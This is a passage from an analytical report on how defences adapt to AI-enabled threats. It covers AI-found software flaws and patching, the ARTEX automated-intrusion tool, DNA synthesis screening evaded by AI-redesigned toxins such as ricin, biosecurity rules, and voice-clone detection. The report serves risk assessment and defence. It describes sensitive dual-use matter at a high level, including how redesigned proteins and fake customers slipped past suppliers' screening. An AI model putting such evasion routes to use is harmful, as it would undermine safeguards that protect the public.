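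Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks of the programme. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed the 271 vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview was available to the public, so anyone who later attacked an up-to-date copy of Firefox with a similar model would be unable to exploit them.

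The Firefox case is close to an ideal example of adaptation. When a more capable model appeared, a defender used it to remove flaws that attackers could otherwise have found with the same kind of model. A comparison against a 2023 baseline that assumed Firefox still had these flaws would overstate the harm a new model could do to Firefox users today.

The number 271 does not measure how many flaws remain or how much safer Firefox became, though. Some flaws are much more useful to an attacker than others, and an attacker may need to combine several to do serious damage. Mozilla also controls its own code and employs people who can repair it, advantages that many other defenders lack.

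By May 22, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, including 400 rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

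Organisations outside the partnership were also patching vulnerabilities. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, its business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100. Anthropic said this was faster than open-source repair largely because the businesses were fixing their own code.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies build products on it. Anthropic also used Claude models to search this code, and there are detailed public counts of repairs for this part of the programme.

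In an email to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures on the dashboard itself. They cover flaws of every severity:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
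| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched another 532 flaws in a little over five months, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. But Anthropic reported almost 3,500 more flaws to them over the same period, between six and seven for each one patched, so the number without a known patch roughly tripled.

Defenders seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which 75 (14%) had patches. That leaves 22 patches for the roughly 1,066 less serious reports, or about 2%. A raw count of unpatched flaws therefore somewhat overstates the remaining danger.

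By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 flaws to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one. It says that human review limits how quickly it can report flaws, and that many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported.

A lack of people has also slowed repairs. Maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other sources, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic said the number of patches in May was also low because many reports were less than 90 days old and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The age of the reports explains less of the November figures, since even the newest of the May reports were by then more than five months old. Anthropic still warned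 that patches are a lagging indicator because they take a long time to create.

The security expert Schneier criticised the programme in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release in detail. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, partners had less of a head start than Anthropic hoped, because attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with models on the market.

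The security company VulnCheck counted the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a total of only 217. It counts just 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Anthropic's higher figure of 629 includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to Anthropic's reports, which may explain some of the difference. Either figure is a small fraction of the 5,087 reports.

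Some items on lists of AI-found flaws do not need a patch. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had marked about 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. Anthropic's own rate of confirmed findings, 94.2%, includes real flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers may never fix because they pose little danger in practice.

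The figures for the whole programme are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that open-source scanning had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because it had survey answers from only some of its partners.

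Those counts cover verified flaws, and verification happens before anyone writes a patch. If partners repaired their code as thoroughly as Mozilla did, the programme removed a very large number of flaws, but if they repaired only 12%, as open-source maintainers did, more than 110,000 would remain. Large companies working on their own code probably did better than volunteers, but a risk assessor should not lower an estimate of today's risk just because flaws have been found.

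By October, Anthropic (2026) itself was saying that the programme had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It offered open-source projects free regular scans, along with proposed patches. The White House had announced a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws on July 14. A shared record could help reduce duplicate reports, but maintainers would still have to write and test the repairs.

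AI can do some of that work, and many of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. But The Hacker News cites research by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-generated patches can introduce new security problems. Patches therefore still need testing, and a maintainer who receives a proposed patch with every report has to check each one.

### Whether the repairs outweigh better attacks

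Nearly all the flaws on the growing list of unpatched ones existed before Claude found them, so the list's growth does not by itself mean that software has become more dangerous. Each repair removes one flaw, and attackers can use the rest only after finding them. To judge whether defenders' position is improving, an assessor has to compare the repairs with how much better attackers have become at finding flaws.

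Suppose defenders fix a share f of the flaws on a list, while better AI makes attackers k times as likely to find any particular one. The number of flaws that attackers can use then changes by a factor of:

k × (1 − f)

With 12% of the flaws fixed, the number of unfixed flaws that attackers can expect to find falls only if their chance of finding each one has risen by less than about 14%. If that chance has doubled, defenders must fix half the flaws to keep the number from rising. If it has risen tenfold, they must fix 90%. Several of Anthropic's partners said their rate of finding flaws had increased more than tenfold, though attackers with weaker models would gain less.

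This calculation weights all flaws equally, which understates the value of the repairs. Maintainers patch serious flaws first. Defenders and attackers with similar models will also tend to find the same flaws, so the repaired flaws are probably ones that attackers would have found. But the calculation also overstates the value of the repairs by counting a patch as complete protection as soon as it is released, when many users may not install it for months.

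In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026), Anthropic says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found independently by another. It no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. From January 1, 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws before it publishes them, and 45 days for the rest. It will also wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch comes out before sharing full technical details.

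The new deadlines show defenders changing their habits in response to AI, but they may also do harm. If a maintainer cannot finish a patch in 30 days, publication will reveal the flaw to attackers before it can be fixed. Staying silent is also risky, because an attacker may find the flaw independently and use it against people who don't know they are at risk. The more likely this is, the less a long period of secrecy protects anyone. Anthropic accepts that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports where possible.

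In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch, which would be well within the new deadline. But only 75 of 530 such flaws had patches by then. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest cases, and the typical wait could be much longer. In November, Anthropic had still not made public some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave their maintainers another 30 days.

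### How quickly attackers use a known flaw

Attackers were getting faster well before the current generation of AI models. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits from ten sources. It measured the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, and found these medians:

| Year | Median time to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 days |
| 2021 | 68 days |
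| 2023 | 5.3 days |
| 2025 | 0 days |

A median of zero means that for at least half of the flaws studied, attackers had an exploit by the day of disclosure. The share of such flaws rose from 19% to 54% over the period. Even defenders who responded immediately to the public announcement would have had no head start on these flaws.

There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. They cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so they do not describe the typical flaw, which may never be exploited. If the years in the table are years of disclosure, recent flaws have also had less time for a late exploit to appear, which pulls the recent medians down. For example, nobody could yet have observed a delay of 771 days for a flaw disclosed in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that develops AI security tools, and argues in the paper for continuous defence by AI agents.

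The direction of the change is still plausible, and its timing affects the choice of baseline. Most of the fall, from 771 days to 68, happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so an assessor who compared 2018 with 2025 and attributed the whole change to AI would greatly overstate AI's effect. But by 2023 the median was already only 5.3 days. Attackers have gained at most about five days since then on this measure, which cannot show further improvement once they exploit flaws before disclosure.

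How quickly attackers exploit a flaw is also separate from how many targets they attack. A skilled team might exploit a flaw on the first day but have time for only a few targets. If AI lets them attack a hundred organisations at once, the median time to exploitation stays at zero days while the damage grows.

### Systems that take longest to protect

Many organisations depend on software they cannot update quickly. A bank or hospital might need to check that a patch works with old equipment before installing it, and a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, because the makers can't always resolve them within its new deadlines of 30 or 45 days.

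A repair to shared code can also take a long time to reach everyone who uses it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a program for encrypting communications that runs on billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The maintainers have patched it, and Anthropic's dashboard would count that as one repair. But each manufacturer that built wolfSSL into a product has to include the patch in an update, and the product's owner has to install it. Anthropic notes that the patches it counts may not be widely installed.

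The first Glasswing partners included few organisations from some of the most exposed industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. In October the company said many areas of technology were still dangerously exposed and the people defending critical infrastructure were severely short of resources. It began sending engineers to help them. These efforts may well reduce risk later, but they started after the most capable defenders had been using the model for months.

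Smaller organisations face another obstacle. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, since a request to find a flaw can come from a defender or an attacker. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. A large company with a security department is more likely to apply than a small business whose office manager looks after the computers. The small business benefits mainly when its suppliers fix their products and install the updates automatically.

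Noa Hen, a co-founder of the security firm Alt Security, thinks corporate computer systems could take another three to five years to become sufficiently resilient. In an interview for *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), she blamed the amount of old technology that companies still have to replace, and said that security teams were receiving more warnings than they could deal with. Her estimate is a judgement, and her company has an interest in the demand for security work, but the estimate is consistent with the open-source figures on the shortage of people to make repairs.

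Alt Security's findings also suggest that organisations are adding new flaws while they repair old ones. The firm examined software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants connect to other programs. It found dozens of vulnerabilities, mostly in how developers had used the standard. The five it had made public had been fixed, but many of the others had not. After some initial work by people, the researchers used AI to speed up the search, which took three days.

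An assessor who updates the baseline to include today's patches should also include today's new software. A company might have repaired every flaw it had in 2023 and still be easier to attack than it was then, because it has since connected an AI assistant to its customer records. In the notation R(a, d), d, the state of society's defences, can get worse as well as better.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

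Criminals and governments were using AI to break into real organisations by the second half of 2026. On November 13 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses language models to carry out several stages of an intrusion. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the tool can work with any large language model. One AI company's safeguards are therefore of limited use in stopping it.

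Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints part of the alert, which says attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and several other industries. Some had gained privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has, in under three hours from first choosing a target. In one set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another case they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts belonging to other organisations.

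The tool's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but other people had already copied and modified it. In a summary of later reporting, ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24. Researchers first saw 7,596 of them, or 90%, after the developer had removed the original. Some of the panels belonged to security researchers and professional testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers, but it does show that the tool kept spreading after the original was removed.

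The FBI issued a broader warning on December 5 about attacks on governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. People were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks, while AI added speed and scale. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local organisations. According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI's notice did not name any victims or give the number of incidents.

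Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically and to require a person's approval for payments. Neither measure depends on a patch. Automatic containment can limit an intruder who moves too fast for staff to respond, and a second check on payments can prevent a loss even after a break-in. Early in the Glasswing programme, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. Such defences may reduce harm sooner than patching old software, and a count of patches would not measure their effect.

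People can easily blame AI for unrelated outages. In the week of the FBI's first alert, Microsoft 365 suffered a widespread outage and American air traffic controllers halted flights across the country. Several large banks had problems a few days later. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported on November 17 that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX and that there was no evidence of a connection. Counting them as AI-assisted attacks would make it look as though AI had caused a sudden jump in harm.

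Documented attacks with AI agents clearly increased in 2026, since ARTEX did not exist at the start of the year. Total attacks, and the losses from them, did not necessarily increase by the same amount. Some criminals probably used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. As AI becomes an ordinary tool, AI-assisted attacks can rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same, just as frauds involving a mobile phone rose when most people started carrying one.

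Few of the flaws found by Claude have led to known attacks. VulnCheck identified 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. This low number does not prove that defenders fixed the flaws in time. Attackers never use most published flaws, so the number would be about as low if these flaws had never been very useful to them. Many of Claude's findings were also not yet public, and some attacks may take months to be discovered.

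A better test would compare similar organisations with different levels of protection. Anthropic admitted partners to Glasswing in two main groups, about 50 in April and 150 in June. If the first group suffered successful attacks less often in those two months than before April, that would be some evidence that early access had helped. Anthropic chose different kinds of organisations for each group, and two months is a short time to install repairs. Still, the comparison could provide an estimate of how many incidents the programme prevented, which can't be worked out from a count of patches. Without such an estimate, an assessor can reasonably treat the flaws Mozilla repaired as closed for people with an updated browser, but has no good basis for lowering their overall estimate of the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

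## How screening of DNA orders responds

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs physical material as well as instructions. A file that describes a virus can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into DNA. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check an order before they ship it. Bernardi and colleagues would class such a check as avoidance, because it keeps attackers from something they need.

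### How a supplier checks an order

DNA is a chain of chemical units, which biologists write as a string of letters. A customer sends the supplier the string they want, and the supplier's software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two levels of comparison: the software compares the letters themselves, and also the protein the DNA would produce, since different strings can produce the same protein. If the match is close enough, the software flags the order for further review.

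Many flagged orders are legitimate, because vaccine researchers often need DNA from dangerous pathogens. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Staff review doubtful cases and can ask the customer for more information or refuse the order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking customers who order gene-length DNA, but names cost as a major barrier to wider screening.

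The software works well on dangerous sequences that have not been disguised. The American standards agency NIST sent test sequences to the developers of several screening tools without telling them which were dangerous. All the tools caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*.

DNA suppliers identify orders they should refuse by using software that checks whether a sequence resembles a dangerous one already in its databases. AI protein design tools can produce a sequence that looks quite different from the dangerous one but might still do the same thing.

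### The weakness and the repair

Microsoft scientists Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann began testing this in 2023. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they worked with the biochemist David Baker to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all passed the screening. When Horvitz's team presented the result at a workshop, a White House biosecurity official advised them not to distribute their paper.

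The team then ran a much larger study, published in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). They used open-source AI design tools to generate roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people, and ran them through four screening tools. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

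The developers of the screening tools then updated their software, but about 3% of the variants still got through, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 75%, which describes the worst tool. Wittmann and colleagues report a large improvement for the variants most likely to keep the original protein's function, which are the ones an attacker would want.

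The repair took 10 months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team worked confidentially with suppliers and biosecurity specialists, then published on October 2, 2025. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, dates the first internal report to October 27, 2023, so the weakness stayed out of the scientific literature for almost two years, compared with the usual 90 days for a software flaw.

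Once a fix exists, it is easier to deploy in DNA screening than in ordinary software. A hospital has to patch every vulnerable computer, but an update to one screening tool covers every order that passes through it, without any action by the public.

Wittmann and several of the same colleagues have since tested whether the updated tools recognise a redesigned sequence from short pieces of it (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They cut 5,505 harmful sequences, most of them redesigned, into about 700,000 pieces. Two of the four tools remained reliable on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. The third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

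The tools still differed considerably, with scores for 50-nucleotide pieces ranging from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so it reveals little about the designs that got through the first time. Several of the researchers work for companies that supply DNA or screening software, which gave the team access to the tools but also gives those companies an interest in the result.

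### What the repair does to the added risk

The *Science* study is one of the clearest examples of society adapting to AI. Researchers found that a new AI capability had weakened the screening of DNA orders, and suppliers changed the screening before anyone was known to have exploited the weakness.

It also fits the third premise of the argument against pre-AI baselines, that defences must prevent more of the harm people do with AI than of the harm they would do without it. Screening tools already caught nearly all the original proteins, so almost all of the update's benefit comes from catching AI-designed ones. In the notation R(a, d), the update lowers R(new, new) but barely changes R(old, new). An assessor who combined today's design tools with 2023 screening software would overstate how much those tools add to the risk.

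In the same case, an assessor who assumed in early 2024 that screening worked as well as it always had would have made the opposite mistake and understated the risk from AI. The update mostly restored protection that AI had taken away. The design tools were open-source, so anyone could have used them during the months when suppliers were still working on the update.

How large either mistake would have been depends on whether the redesigned proteins work. The *Science* study was done entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins. Wittmann and colleagues describe a later laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. It suggested that the design tools may not be able to change a sequence enough to evade updated screening while keeping the protein functional. This is reassuring about the tools tested, but it also means the original weakness may have been less dangerous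 than the number of missed variants suggests, in which case the repair prevented less harm.

Suppliers also had help from friendly researchers, who found the weakness, told them about it and kept it secret while the suppliers repaired it. A real attacker would have placed an order without warning anyone. The 10 months cover only the industry's response after somebody had found the problem, and finding one could take much longer. Whether the total is short enough depends on what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads from the leading models to everyone else.

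No one has reported an attack that the update stopped. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins. Computer defenders can, at least in principle, count break-ins before and after a patch. Biosecurity researchers have almost no recorded attempts to count, so they can measure how many test sequences a tool catches but not how many attacks it prevents.

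The protection may not last either. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening based on resemblance to become less effective as AI design improves, and to fail if AI can produce working proteins that barely resemble known ones, which they think current tools largely cannot do. The usual proposal is software that judges a sequence by its predicted function instead of its resemblance to known ones, but nobody has a version ready for use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free automated screening service, similarly suggests that screening could keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, while advances in protein design gradually undermine it.

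### What the rules require

An updated screening tool helps only when suppliers use it, and most countries do not require them to screen orders. Governments have long known about the danger. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from chemicals. Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2010, the US government published its first guidance, which was voluntary.

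In April 2024 the White House issued a stronger framework, which required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two planned stages. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would have to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From October 13, 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also need ways to detect short sequences that could together form a dangerous longer one.

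The second stage never took effect in that form. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that a new version would follow. The new version came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Until then, suppliers and universities had only a framework that the government had promised to change.

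The new policy is stricter than the old framework, which relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. NIST will now test the screening tools, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, and the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

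The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job not authorised by an approved screening tool, with limited exceptions for offline work. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the old framework would have introduced the 50-nucleotide minimum.

The screening requirement still applies only to people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The 2025 executive order had aimed to extend screening to this research, but the new policy only encourages it. NTI, a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little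 reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) many scientists and former officials call for a legal requirement to screen.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but worried that determined buyers could get around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Makers may offer to replace them or buy them back, but don't have to. Endy also doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do its new work in time.

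Britain and the European Union have taken different approaches. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare their rules:

| Place | Main measure | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Issued November 2026; full effect October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, through the suppliers they use |
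| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Published October 2024; voluntary | Nobody |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if adopted |

The European proposal would go furthest, with national governments auditing suppliers and fining those that broke the rules up to 5% of their annual global revenue. An assessor can't count it as a defence until it becomes law. In late 2026, none of the three places legally required all suppliers to screen orders.

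### How many suppliers screen

Less than 10% of DNA suppliers are known to screen orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. The count also gives small firms the same weight as global companies, and most of the largest suppliers do screen. The share of DNA orders that are screened is therefore probably much higher than 10%.

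For ordinary customers, the share of orders screened matters more than the share of companies that screen, but an attacker can choose where to buy. Even if 90% of the world's synthetic DNA came from suppliers that screened, an attacker would still have plenty of others to choose from. Zakaria and colleagues argue that the least strict suppliers set the level of protection for everyone. They add that suppliers can save money and deliver faster by not screening, which attracts customers away from those that do.

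One response is to make suppliers with weak screening harder to identify. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe this as one of the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, an organisation that funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio also wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed about 28% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would do much better.

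American rules can have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and say that foreign companies would have to follow American rules to sell to them. They think requirements for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. The November policy should reach fewer orders, since it leaves out private buyers.

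Even suppliers that screen orders can fail to stop dangerous ones. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers posed as a made-up organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments from which someone could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders and check customers.

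The test, which did not depend on AI-designed proteins, exposed a weakness that attackers could have used in 2023 or earlier. This complicates the comparison with a pre-AI world. If people can already get around screening without AI, a design tool that helps them do so adds less risk at this step than it would if screening were otherwise strong, and an update that defeats the tool removes less risk.

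There is therefore a good case for lowering an estimate of today's risk where suppliers have updated their software and check customers carefully, but the case is weak for other suppliers. Screening also does not stop attackers who don't need synthetic DNA. Gronvall warned that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without building it from scratch.

### Detection, vaccines and protective equipment

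If an attacker gets past the suppliers and releases a pathogen that spreads, society has to rely on defences that take longer to work. Gronvall called screening only one of many measures and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

Whatever its origin, the COVID-19 pandemic gives the best recent evidence of how long such defences take. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a stress test of disease surveillance. When health authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of unusual pneumonia on December 31, 2019, people had already been falling ill for weeks. Such delays matter because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, raising the alarm 30 days sooner means facing one sixty-fourth as many cases.

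Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on December 18, 342 days after the genome appeared, and most people got their first dose in 2021 or later. Development was unusually fast, since earlier vaccines had usually taken years. The Group of Seven countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

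Designing the vaccine took two of those 342 days, and trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only those two days, although it might help in other ways, such as finding a design that works better or can be made before an outbreak. An attacker who uses AI to design a pathogen does not have to run clinical trials or supply billions of people. Improvements in biological design may therefore help attackers sooner than they help defenders who are waiting for a vaccine.

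Protective equipment can work from the first day of an outbreak because a good mask filters the air whichever pathogen is in it. It works equally well whether or not the attacker used AI. But it has to be bought and stored in advance. Hospitals in many countries ran short of masks and gowns in the spring of 2020, and manufacturers took months to increase production. A government adapts by stockpiling equipment before an outbreak. If it plans to order masks after one begins, it still faces most of the early harm.

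| Defence | Time to respond | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Update to screening software | 10 months in the *Science* study | Suppliers that screen |
| Binding American rules | 15 months past the deadline, then 11 more to full effect | Funding and staff to test the tools |
| Detection of an outbreak | Weeks for COVID-19 | Laboratories and routine monitoring |
| New vaccine | 342 days for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | A suitable technology and factories |
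| Masks and other equipment | Immediate from a stockpile; months from new production | The stockpile |

The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021. One successful attack with a pathogen that spread as widely could kill as many people, and an attacker might choose a deadlier one. Many of the proteins in the *Science* study could not cause a disaster on this scale. Ricin, for example, can kill people but does not spread between them. An assessor should therefore estimate the damage from a screening failure separately for toxins and for contagious pathogens.

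For contagious pathogens, even a small change in probability matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody gets past screening and starts a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. The expected loss would be 14,900 lives a year. If better screening halved the chance, it would save an average of 7,450 lives a year. Yet a decade without such an attack would be about 99% likely under the old screening and 99.5% likely under the new. The absence of an attack so far is therefore almost no evidence of whether screening has kept up with AI.

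## How habits, rules and institutions respond

An update to DNA screening software protects even people who have never heard of it. But fraud and political manipulation target people directly, so protection against them depends much more on how people behave. Individuals can become more suspicious of what they see and hear, organisations can change their procedures, and governments can require people to disclose when they use AI.

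### Recognising AI-made voices

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had cloned the voice for $150, using a service from ElevenLabs that costs as little as $5 a month.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs to clone 220 voices and played clips to 604 people. Without being told that some voices might be AI-made, about half of the listeners judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person. They thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. With two similar-sounding real people, the typical listener made that mistake only 11% of the time.

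The other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-made. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and people did better with longer ones. The speakers were also strangers, so someone listening to a relative might notice more.

Half the clips in this test were clones, whereas almost all ordinary phone calls are genuine. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 calls use a cloned voice, and people judge them as accurately as these listeners did. If they hung up on every voice they suspected, they would stop 6 of the 10 cloned calls but also hang up on about 3,260 genuine callers.

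*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares how well listeners distinguished real voices from fake ones in a new test and in one from 2021. Accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, meaning that listeners mistook more of them for fakes.

If people had only become more suspicious, they should also have caught more fakes. They didn't, probably because the fakes had become more convincing, and without the extra suspicion they might have caught fewer. In the notation R(a, d), both the attackers' AI (a) and society's defences (d) had changed. Playing the 2021 fakes to today's listeners would help separate the two effects.

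Results of such tests depend heavily on the voices. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many earlier studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%, and how the fakes were made could change average accuracy by up to 20%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used scripts like those of real scam calls and found accuracy of only 37.5%, worse than guessing. But they tested 22 people, with two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those particular voices.

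### Whether training or experience helps

Training has worked better for images than for voices. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,112 Americans. The most successful lesson listed common errors in AI-made images, such as missing or merged fingers, and showed an example of each. A written list without pictures helped less, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

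Geissler and colleagues tested people immediately and again two weeks later, with new images, then repeated the whole experiment with 561 others. These are the shares of fake images that people recognised after the illustrated lesson, compared with people who had no lesson:

| Experiment | Lesson, same day | No lesson, same day | Lesson, two weeks later | No lesson, two weeks later |
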